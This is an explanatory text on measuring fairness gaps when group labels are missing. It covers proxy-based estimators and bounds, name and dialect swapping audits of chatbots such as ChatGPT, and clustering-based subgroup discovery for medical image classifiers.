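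The weighted estimator does worse than thresholding in the random case. With equal groups, everyone labelled A has an 80% chance of being in A, and everyone labelled B has a 20% chance. The weighted estimate is (0.8 × 430 + 0.2 × 370)/500 = 0.836 for A and 0.764 for B, a gap of only 7.2 points. The bias formula gives the same result. Within each label, the covariance for A is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.032. Dividing by A's share of 0.5 gives 0.064, so the estimate for A is too low by 0.064 and the estimate for B is too high by the same amount.

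Dividing by 0.6 works if members of the same group are equally likely to be detected whether or not the attribute classifier guesses their group correctly. The weighted estimator works if members of different groups who receive the same guess are equally likely to be detected. These assumptions can't both be true if there is a real gap and the classifier misreads some patients from both groups. Without some true group labels, the auditor can't test which assumption is closer to the truth.

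### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that more data doesn't remove this uncertainty. Unless the proxy data perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes, different gaps fit the same records equally well. They recommend reporting the smallest and largest gaps that fit.

Their method uses one dataset with outcomes and proxy data, and another with groups and proxy data, such as a census. Suppose that, among patients with the same proxy data, a share p belongs to group A and a share d was detected. The share who are both in group A and detected must lie between

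max(0, p + d − 1) and min(p, d).

In the random case above, 400 of the 500 patients labelled A really belong to A, and the disease classifier detected 430 of the 500. It missed only 70, so it must have detected at least 330 of the 400. Another 100 A patients were labelled B, and it could have detected any number of them. It therefore detected between 330 and 500 of A's patients, which leaves between 470 and 300 for B. The gap could be anything from 66% − 94% = −28 points to 100% − 60% = 40 points.

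More accurate guesses of group membership narrow the range considerably. If the attribute classifier misclassified only a random 5% of each group, the gap would have to be between 8 and 28 points, which is enough to establish that A is better served. Both ranges are valid only if the auditor knows the error rate among sick patients. If the outside data give only the error rate for patients in general, the range is wider.

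Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxy data. Every range contained both the true gap and zero. They got clearer results for an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. With variants of two genes as proxy data, the ranges showed that the algorithm was less likely to recognise a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others. Adding the patients' current medications to the proxy data showed that the algorithm was more likely to recognise this need in Black patients than in others. The direction of the gap between White and Black patients remained unclear.

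In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) build a similar range by generating many combined datasets. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census gives occupation and ethnicity. The program searches for joint distributions of all three that fit both sources and calculates the gap for each. Across 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true gap in approval rates, but it was 57 points wide on average.

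Across all the simulations, the average over each range was off by only 0.2 points on average, but the standard deviation was 15 points. Large errors in both directions had cancelled out, so the small average error doesn't help an auditor assessing a single hospital. A wide range can still be useful when the gap is large. In a test on US income data, every possible ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment. The experiments with ranges covered only three yes/no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

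### Estimating the error rate from three guesses

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, estimate the error rate without any true labels by comparing three attribute classifiers. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each classifier misclassifies 20% of patients, independently of the other two. All three will agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of patients, which an auditor can observe directly. Solving (1 − e)³ + e³ = 0.52 for the error rate e gives 0.2 or 0.8, and the auditor can rule out 0.8 if the guesses are better than chance. The full method also estimates the group sizes and allows error rates to differ by group and by decision.

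The method depends on the attribute classifiers making independent mistakes. If all three rely on surnames, they will often be wrong about the same people, and the estimated error rate will be too low. Three copies of the same classifier would always agree, so the auditor would conclude that e = 0 and report the uncorrected 12 points.

Zhu and colleagues tested their correction on COMPAS, a set of US court records that researchers use to predict reoffending. Three existing models guessed from names whether defendants were Black, with an average accuracy of 69%. The true gap in predictions was about 20 points. Depending on the prediction model, the error in the estimated gap was 41–51% of the true gap when using the guesses directly, 58–67% with the weighted estimator, and 11–31% with the correction. For the gap in equal opportunity, the correction reduced the error from 49–60% to 6–29%.

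These results are surprisingly good, since three models that all use names probably share some mistakes. The figures come from a simplified version with one set of error rates for all decisions, and on COMPAS the version with separate rates was usually less accurate. In a second test on photographs of faces, the researchers added random errors that met the method's requirements, so its success there is weaker evidence about real guesses. They suggest checking independence with a statistical test on the guesses. But even good attribute classifiers with independent mistakes will agree because they predict the same trait, so without true labels, a simple test of agreement can't show whether they also share mistakes.

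Zhu and colleagues recommend weak guesses partly for privacy, since an unreliable guess reveals less about the person. An auditor can also add random errors to the guesses and correct for them in the group totals.

### Estimating group shares

An auditor doesn't need to know which patients belong to group B, only how many do. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use methods from quantification, a field that estimates the share of each class in a set without trying to classify each member correctly. Group B's sensitivity is

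(B's share of detected patients × number detected) / (B's share of sick patients × number sick).

In the running example this is (0.4375 × 800)/(0.5 × 1,000) = 350/500 = 0.70. The simplest way to estimate a share is to count the guesses and adjust the count:

true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the random case, the attribute classifier correctly labels 80% of B patients and wrongly labels 20% of A patients as B. It labels 370 of the 800 detected patients as B, or 46.25%. Adjusting for these error rates gives a share of (0.4625 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4375, or 350 patients, which is the true number.

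This approach can also handle cases where all the misread B patients were detected ones. The attribute classifier then labels 340 of the 800 detected patients as B, or 42.5%. Adjusting with the overall recognition rate of 80% would give a share of 37.5%, or 300 patients, which is too few. But a labelled sample of detected patients would show that the classifier recognises only 250 of the 350 detected B patients, or 71.4%. Using that rate gives (0.425 − 0.2)/(0.714 − 0.2) = 0.4375, which is again the correct 350 patients. Fabris and colleagues therefore train separate estimators for people with positive and negative predictions.

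The labels used to guess group membership come from an extra dataset, perhaps a voluntary survey, that records people's groups and the inputs that the audited model uses. An audit of sensitivity also needs their diagnoses. Fabris and colleagues tested only demographic parity, on three standard datasets. In one experiment, they changed the group shares among people with positive or negative predictions, going as far as 0% and 100%, so that the shares no longer matched those in the extra dataset. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points.

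| Method | US incomes, by sex | COMPAS, by race | Taiwanese credit cards, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Weighted | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Adjusted count | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 |
| Repeated updating | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

The last method estimates a group's share from the probabilities, adjusts everyone's probability to fit that share, and repeats until the figures stop changing. It was the most accurate on all three datasets, but on two of them its average error was nearly as large as the 20-point gap in the running example. In other tests, Fabris and colleagues showed that some methods can estimate the gap precisely while guessing individuals' groups badly. This partly answers the objection that an audit exposes traits people chose not to disclose.

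### Adding the model's decision to the guess

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues improve the guess by including the decision itself. If a bank rejects Black applicants more often than White ones from the same neighbourhood, a rejection is evidence about the applicant's race. Their version of BISG is

P(race | surname, place, decision) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place, decision).

The census can't provide the last term, so the auditor needs some records that include both race and decisions. The method starts from the census counts for each place and updates them with these records. For places with no such records, it uses the census counts alone.

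The estimated gap is correct if the guesses are right on average for each decision, a condition called mean consistency. In the running example, the guessed probability of belonging to B should average 43.75% among detected patients and 75% among missed ones. The weighted guesses described earlier average 47.75% among detected patients, which is why they understate the gap.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, using party membership in place of a decision. Their estimates of each party's racial make-up were almost exact, while ordinary BISG was consistently inaccurate, most of all for minorities. A related method also uses income, loan amount and other details to guess race. On 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, it estimated approval rates for all four racial groups more accurately than a BISG-style guess from location.

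The researchers trained on half of the voters and 70% of the mortgage applications, so both tests used many labels from the population under audit. An auditor with a million labelled records could calculate the gap directly. The experiments did not test the more useful case of a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients and many thousands of unlabelled ones.

### When the borrowed data come from a different population

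All these methods rely on labels or assumptions that come from outside the unlabelled records and may not fit the patients under audit. Suppose the attribute classifier's error rate is 20% at this hospital, but the auditor uses a 10% rate from another hospital. The corrected gap would be 12/(1 − 0.2) = 15 points, whereas the 20% rate would give 12/(1 − 0.4) = 20 points. If the other hospital's rate was 30%, the corrected gap would be 12/(1 − 0.6) = 30 points.

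Census figures may also misrepresent a hospital's patients. In the surname example, the neighbourhood was 20% Black and the patient had a 50% chance of being Black. If 40% of the hospital's patients from that neighbourhood are Black, the chance is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0006) = 73%. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, a study of the US health insurance marketplace HealthCare.gov, deals with this by adjusting the guesses to match the races that enrollees reported. This helps if the people who answered resemble those who did not.

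Quantification can correct for changes in group shares, but the adjustment assumes that the attribute classifier identifies each group as accurately as it did before. If a new scanner made B patients harder to identify, the adjusted count would be wrong even with exact error rates from the old scanner.

A calculated range can also miss the true gap. Kallus and colleagues allow the two datasets to contain different mixes of surnames and neighbourhoods, but patients with the same proxy data must have the same chance of belonging to each group in both. If the B patients misread by the attribute classifier were all patients whose disease was missed, and the auditor wrongly believes that the attribute classifier misreads only 5% of each group, the calculated range is −26 to −6 points. The auditor would conclude that B is better served, when A's sensitivity is 20 points higher. In Ramineni and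 colleagues' simulations, the range contained the true gap even when the two datasets disagreed, but it was 57 points wide, so it was likely to contain the true gap anyway.

The safest way to measure the error rate is to ask some of the hospital's own patients, both detected and missed, for their group. If enough sick patients in each group answer, and they are representative, the hospital can measure the gap directly and hardly needs the guesses.

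## Testing chat assistants with names, dialects and past conversations

An auditor who doesn't know who a chatbot's users are can test it with invented users. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor sends the chatbot the same request many times, changes only a cue to the user's identity, and compares the answers. Because the auditor chooses the cue, real users don't have to supply group labels, and the auditor doesn't have to correct for wrong guesses about their groups. Social scientists have long used the same method on people. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of invented job applications. Applications with names like Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

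### How a counterfactual audit works

A typical audit has four steps:

1. Collect requests for which the user's group should make no difference, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss.
2. Add a cue for one group to each request, such as a name, then swap it for a cue for another group.
3. Generate several answers to every version, since a chatbot's answers vary at random.
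4. Score the answers and average the difference over all requests.

The estimated effect of the cue is the average of m(x, c_A) − m(x, c_B) over requests x, where m(x, c) is the average score of the answers to request x with cue c. The requests are the same for both groups, so any systematic difference must come from the cue.

One or two requests are weak evidence of how a chat assistant treats users with different names. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on which of two names the user had. When they replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

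An audit's findings also depend on what it scores. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice as users who stated their age, gender and whether they were immigrants. Neither model refused anyone, so an audit of refusals would have found no difference between users. But GPT-4 used significantly more cautious wording, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. The study was small, with 30 requests and one answer per model for each identity.

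### OpenAI's study of names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large audit of this kind on real chats. They sorted 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks cover only about a third of what users ask. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answered messages with the user's name set to one typical of women or men and of one of four racial groups. The team replayed only the opening message, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

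The researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers in pairs and judge whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. They didn't tell it which answer belonged to which name. In earlier trials where they did, it labelled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the groups.

For each request x, the net stereotype score mentioned earlier is

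h(x) = F(x) − R(x),

where F(x) and R(x) are the shares of pairs that follow and reverse a harmful stereotype. Suppose GPT-4o considers it a harmful stereotype to give a woman the education projects and a man the engineering ones. If both names get each kind of project half the time, 25% of pairs will follow the stereotype by chance and 25% will reverse it, so the net score is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the shares are 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net score is 20%, which is exactly the difference between the two groups' rates.

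In a random sample of chats, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of answer pairs. That average includes many requests that leave little room for a stereotype, such as questions about code. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, and the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo on story writing was over 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as harmful ones, so few of the harmful cases are due to chance. The team found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

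The rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. Stereotyping was about 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for preferred answers.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers asked people to rate pairs of answers to public prompts.

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's average ratings |
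|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 |
| Black and White | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 |

GPT-4o generally found less racial than gender stereotyping, but it may have been worse at judging racial stereotypes. Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic–White comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure, so disagreement among the human raters doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's low agreement with them. The gender results are therefore considerably more reliable than the racial ones. Outside researchers can't repeat the study on the same chats, which are private, but OpenAI published the instructions it uses to give its models a user's profile.

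OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine test for new models. A simulated user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something like a fairy tale. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, this test has over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers to them. GPT-4o still rates the responses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent did slightly better on the test than earlier models.

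OpenAI divides the net score on this test by ten before publishing it, because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use. A model with a net score of 2% would therefore get a published score of 0.2%. This conversion is rough, and prompts that exposed GPT-4o mini's stereotypes may miss those of a newer model. The test also does not cover race.

### Different cues give different results

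A name test is useful evidence about fairness between groups only if other cues for the same groups give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The simulated users asked whether to seek medical care, what salary to request or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose correct answers did not depend on race or gender.

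They used four types of cue:

- **Names.** A memory note gave the user's first name, taken from one of three lists of names typical of Black or White women and men.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, which many but not all Black Americans speak, and a native speaker reviewed the results. "I have had" became "I done had", for example.
- **Past conversations.** The request followed a real conversation between a chatbot and someone from the group, taken from one of two public collections.
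- **Explicit labels.** A memory note stated the user's race, gender or both.

Names and past conversations made up nearly all of the 14.8 million prompts. Only about 14,000 were in dialect.

For each request, the researchers calculated the shift, the average answer with the cue minus the average without it. They then correlated the shifts from two cues across requests. A correlation of 1 means both cues raise or lower the answers to the same requests in the same proportions. The table gives the averages for race.

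| Cues compared | Correlation between shifts |
|---|---|
| Same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, two collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, past conversations and other cue types | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Same group, average across different cue types | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue type | 0.98 |

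The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it stood for. One likely reason is that adding any memory note or earlier conversation changes the answer, whoever it describes. Names and explicit labels were both given as memory notes, which may help explain why their shifts were fairly similar. So agreement between name lists is weak reassurance, since it doesn't show what a dialect test would find.

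A high correlation between groups doesn't rule out bias. If a chatbot told every Black user to ask for $1,000 less than a White user in the same job, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly. So Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, model and type of advice. For dialect, they used the original standard English requests as the White comparison.

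In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race did better, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. The result from a single cue differed from the majority direction among the cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect and past conversations differed from it most often. The majority isn't necessarily right, since several cues can share a flaw.

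Many of these reversals may involve small gaps. The ratios for names and past conversations were mostly close to 1, and with up to a million prompts per test, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Dialect had larger effects. In OLMo 2, it raised the average outcome by 4% and 8% on two types of advice and lowered it by 8% on the third.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more models and tasks in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They tested seven models with two versions each of names, explicit statements and past conversations, varying age, gender and race. The tasks included giving the same kinds of advice, judging medical claims, deciding who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, and writing about political issues.

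They found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts. A chatbot will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever the cue, and this alone makes the answers correlate strongly.

The gaps between groups were less consistent. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering eight tasks and three traits. Names in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation, produced a significant difference in only one comparison. Past conversations written by real people produced one in nine comparisons, and users' statements of their own identity produced one in 20 of the 24. An auditor who tested only names could therefore conclude that the models treated groups almost equally, even though stated identities produced differences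 in most comparisons.

Tests that state a user's identity probably exaggerate its effect in ordinary use. A user who mentions their age just before a question may seem to want an answer suited to it, and few users introduce themselves this way. Real conversations are closer to normal use, but Weeber and colleagues had only five for each group and did not control their topics, so some of the nine differences could come from what those few people happened to discuss.

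### Why the cues disagree

Cues differ in how clearly they identify a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users as Black from an explicit label, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list, 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from past conversations. A test with a weak cue may find no bias because the model has not connected the cue with the group. However, a model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to what it represents internally.

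A model can also respond to a cue without identifying the user's group. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. OLMo 2 may have responded to the grammar or the informal style.

Cues convey more than identity. Past conversations make the prompt longer and introduce a topic, while writing the prompt in dialect lowers its reading level, a measure based on sentence length and word complexity. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how the answers related to reading level, the race in the cue and the race the model guessed. The answers were significantly related to reading level in all nine combinations of model and advice type, and to guessed race in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White,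 but the race in the cue made no significant difference.

Auditors should use several cues that occur in real conversations and report the result for each, because a pooled average could show no gap if a name test and a dialect test found gaps in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend measuring what else each cue changes, such as reading level, before attributing an effect to race or gender.

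### What cue swapping misses

A test that changes only the user's name and keeps the request fixed does not measure unfairness that comes from how groups write or what they ask. Suppose a chatbot ignores names but gives a good answer to 90% of requests in standard English and 80% of the same requests in a dialect. If 10% of group A's requests and 50% of group B's are in the dialect, group A gets good answers 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89% of the time, and group B gets them 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% of the time.

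The real gap is 4 points. A name test would show no gap, and a dialect test would show a gap of 10 points. To get from 10 to 4, the auditor has to multiply 10 points by the difference in how often the two groups use the dialect, which is 40 percentage points here. Measuring that difference requires data from people whose group is known, so the auditor still needs demographic labels to find out how real users fare.

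Name swapping also misses differences in what users ask about. Younger users, for example, ask about job hunting more often. A provider in the EU could cite these limitations when explaining why it needs data on its real users' ethnicity.

Most audits also cover only a single exchange. In real use, a hesitant answer may lead the user to ask for less, and the chatbot may store that as a preference and apply it for months. Single-exchange audits can't measure these effects, and simulating them requires assumptions about how people from each group would reply.

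Some groups have no recognisable cue. No list of first names identifies people with a disability, and Weeber and colleagues had no names for non-binary users, so they used unisex ones. When gender was stated explicitly, however, the models could be over 5 percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men at judging disputes and medical claims. Name tests also over-represent typical members of a group, because researchers choose the names most strongly associated with it and so largely leave out, for example, Black users called Michael.

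A chat assistant may not have access to the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to it in only about 15% of chats at the time. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that other information about users probably affects fairness too.

### Auditing with real users

One alternative is to test chatbots through real users' accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, divided equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers compared these answers with offline ones, which the same models gave to the same prompts without any user history.

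The in-use answers varied much more than the offline ones. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of offline answers but only 35% of in-use ones. For one medical exam question, users collectively received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared offline. The researchers chose exam questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so this result is weak evidence of how often users get wrong answers overall.

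Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because a chat product also has hidden instructions and filters that a developer's direct connection to the model may lack. Simulated users help to separate these effects from personalisation. Wang and colleagues gave the models either someone's past conversations or an invented profile, then ran 514 exam questions for ten such users. The scores varied by about 3.7 points, the difference between the first and fifth models on a public ranking. A safety or accuracy test on a chatbot with no memory can therefore be a poor guide to what users will experience.

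This design captures the effects of memory and long use, but it has two weaknesses as a fairness audit. Everyone pastes the same questions, so it still misses differences in what people ask. It also needs far more participants than a test with invented users. With 200 Black and 200 White users of one chatbot, the 95% margin of error on a difference in a yes/no answer can be as large as

1.96 × √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) ≈ 0.10,

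or 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 19,000 users from each group. Eloundou and colleagues could measure stereotypes in fewer than one in 1,000 answer pairs only because they could generate as many answers as they wanted.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard called situated interaction auditing. Auditors would keep the request the same, use naturally occurring cues, test them in combination and, where possible, follow whole conversations. They would also choose several measures in advance, so they couldn't run many and report only those that showed a difference.

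To demonstrate their proposal, Abeliuk and colleagues sent requests in Spanish to three models under Chilean names associated with high or low social status. Most differences were small, but employment advice was an exception. GPT-4o mini's answers were more positive in tone for high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen 2.5 7B's were more positive for low-status names, by 0.37. Qwen 3.6 27B showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers tested many combinations without correcting for all of them together. They also used only names and single exchanges, so the study illustrates only part of their proposal. The differences between models do suggest that each one has to be audited separately.

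Abeliuk and colleagues also call for a large collection of real conversations with information about the users. This would let auditors study the differences in topic and style that cue swapping removes, but participants would have to disclose both their group and their chats. The study of anonymised chat logs showed that deleting names offers only limited protection. Volunteers may also use chatbots differently from people who refuse to take part.

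Wang and colleagues suggest that providers give researchers either anonymised user profiles or synthetic profiles that resemble real ones. Synthetic profiles put fewer people's privacy at risk, but they may not reproduce the differences between groups. In Weeber and colleagues' experiments, human conversations showed group differences in nine cases, and conversations written by a language model matched the exact pattern in at most one of them.

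A provider could instead run the audit internally, as OpenAI did. Its researchers used software to remove personal details from the chats, used a language model instead of staff to read them, and published only totals and general descriptions. This keeps users' conversations away from outsiders, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own product.

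## Finding badly served patients by grouping similar images

Auditors can test a language model by changing the name on a chat request, but they can't change a patient's race in an X-ray and leave the rest of the image the same. To audit an image classifier without group labels, they can instead use an algorithm to sort the scans into clusters of similar images, then check whether the classifier does badly on any of them. Researchers call this subgroup discovery or slice discovery. A badly served cluster may reveal a hidden subgroup, a set of similar cases that nobody had labelled as a group.

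### Hidden stratification

One diagnosis often covers several visibly different kinds of case, and a good average result can hide poor results on some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem as "hidden stratification".

Their clearest example is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, who are in the most danger. This suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the drain. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected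 patients whose doctors had already diagnosed the condition.

The team then found that simple clustering pointed to the same fault, since only 17% of scans in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. Clustering failed on X-rays of limbs. That classifier was much better at detecting metal hardware (AUC 0.98) than worn joints (0.76), but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%).

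### From scans to clusters

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. A neural network turns each scan into an embedding. It can be the classifier under audit or an outside model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions.
2. The auditor compresses the embeddings to fewer numbers, often with principal component analysis.
3. Some methods add the classifier's prediction for each scan.
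4. An algorithm forms the clusters. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each scan to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its scans, and repeats until nothing changes. A Gaussian mixture model treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud and gives every scan a probability of belonging to each cloud.
5. The auditor measures sensitivity, specificity or another score in each cluster. This still requires diagnoses.

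Someone has to choose the number of clusters before step 4, and there is no correct answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two to five. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used the Bayesian information criterion, p ln n − 2 ln L, where p is the number of values the clustering model has to estimate, n is the number of scans and L is how well the model fits them. They chose the number of clusters with the lowest result, so an extra cluster had to improve the fit enough to offset the increase in p ln n.

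The best-known method that uses predictions is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which fits a mixture model to embeddings, predictions and true diagnoses. In tests on 1,235 cases with known faults, Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no hidden faults.

### The cardiomegaly study

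Bissoto and colleagues ran the most thorough medical test of a simplified Domino. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus and a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Their version leaves out the true diagnoses, so it can also assign a cluster to a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. How well scan i fits cluster j depends on

P(S = j) · P(zᵢ | S = j) · P(ŷᵢ | S = j)^γ,

where S is the cluster, z the embedding from CLIP, ŷ the classifier's prediction and γ the weight on that prediction. They set γ to 10, which makes the prediction count heavily. Suppose a flagged scan's embedding fits two equally large clusters equally well, and the classifier flags 90% of scans in the first and 60% in the second. With γ = 1, the scan has a 60% chance of belonging to the first cluster. With γ = 10, the chance is 98%.

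The team fitted 15 clusters on one set of 22,263 scans and measured the classifier's performance on another 22,281. For comparison, they divided the second set into 17 overlapping groups by recorded information such as sex, age, race, scan view and other diagnoses.

| Measure | 15 clusters | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
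| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Share of scans showing an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from everyone else's | 7 | 6 |

The highest cluster accuracy in Bissoto and colleagues' detailed results is 0.92, not the 0.90 given in their abstract. Among the recorded groups, sensitivity was lowest for patients with a collapsed lung, at 0.39 with a margin of error of 0.25. Among groups defined by sex, age or race, sensitivity ranged from 0.43 for White patients to 0.60 for Black patients.

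To find out what the scans in each cluster had in common, the researchers compared their recorded information with that of all other scans. The view mattered most. Frontal and side views rarely shared a cluster, and neither did front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and the classifier's scores also distinguished several clusters. Sex had a mild influence on five clusters.

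The data did not explain some of the differences in sensitivity between clusters. For example, two clusters that both featured support devices had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15.

The clusters also depended on the embedding model. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for biomedical images, the gaps were about as large but the clusters were different. Four now featured lung disease, which none had before, and one contained mainly older patients, for whom the classifier's sensitivity was 0.17. A hospital that used only CLIP would have missed that cluster.

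### Why larger gaps need not mean more unfairness

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovery exposes larger disparities than recorded groups do. The numbers support this, but part of the difference comes from how the method forms clusters. When the classifier's predictions help determine each patient's cluster, sensitivity will differ between clusters even if the patients are otherwise alike.

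In the running example, the classifier flags 800 of 1,000 sick patients. Suppose there are also 1,000 healthy patients, of whom it wrongly flags 100. Suppose also that an algorithm puts 90% of flagged patients and 10% of the others in cluster 1, and everyone else in cluster 2. Within the flagged and unflagged groups, the algorithm assigns patients at random.

| Measure | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
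| Sick patients flagged | 720 of 740 | 80 of 260 |
| Sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Healthy patients left alone | 90 of 180 | 810 of 820 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Sensitivity differs by 66 points between two clusters that contain the same kinds of people. Clusters with high sensitivity have low specificity, and vice versa.

The most extreme cluster in the cardiomegaly study fits this pattern. It had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so the classifier flagged nearly everyone in it. The accuracy in this cluster was 0.61, which is about the share of its patients who had an enlarged heart. The classifier's overall figures imply that roughly 58% of the patients it flags have an enlarged heart, so the cluster looks like an ordinary sample of flagged patients. It was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other scans. A low AUC fits the same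 explanation, because patients with similarly high scores are hard to rank.

Measuring the gaps on separate scans doesn't solve this problem, because the method uses the classifier's prediction for each new scan to choose its cluster. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) also found that raising the weight γ widened the gaps, and they chose a value just before the clusters became much less uniform. On skin images, where they set γ to 50, one cluster had an accuracy of 5%. It held 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant, and this cluster, too, may be mostly a collection of false alarms.

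Differences in how common the disease is can also create a gap in accuracy, which equals

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity,

where π is the share of patients who are sick. With the cardiomegaly classifier's overall sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94, accuracy would be 0.90 in a cluster where 8% are sick and 0.65 in one where 61% are. Almost the whole range of accuracies in the study could arise this way, without the classifier being any better or worse at recognising the disease. Bissoto and colleagues point out that prevalence can't explain the differences in sensitivity. That is correct, but clustering on the predictions can.

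Small clusters can produce large gaps in sensitivity by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest grows as more clusters are compared. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is 47% in every cluster, and each cluster has 50 sick patients. With two clusters, the measured sensitivities will differ by about 8 points on average. With 15 clusters, the highest and lowest will differ by about 25 points on average.

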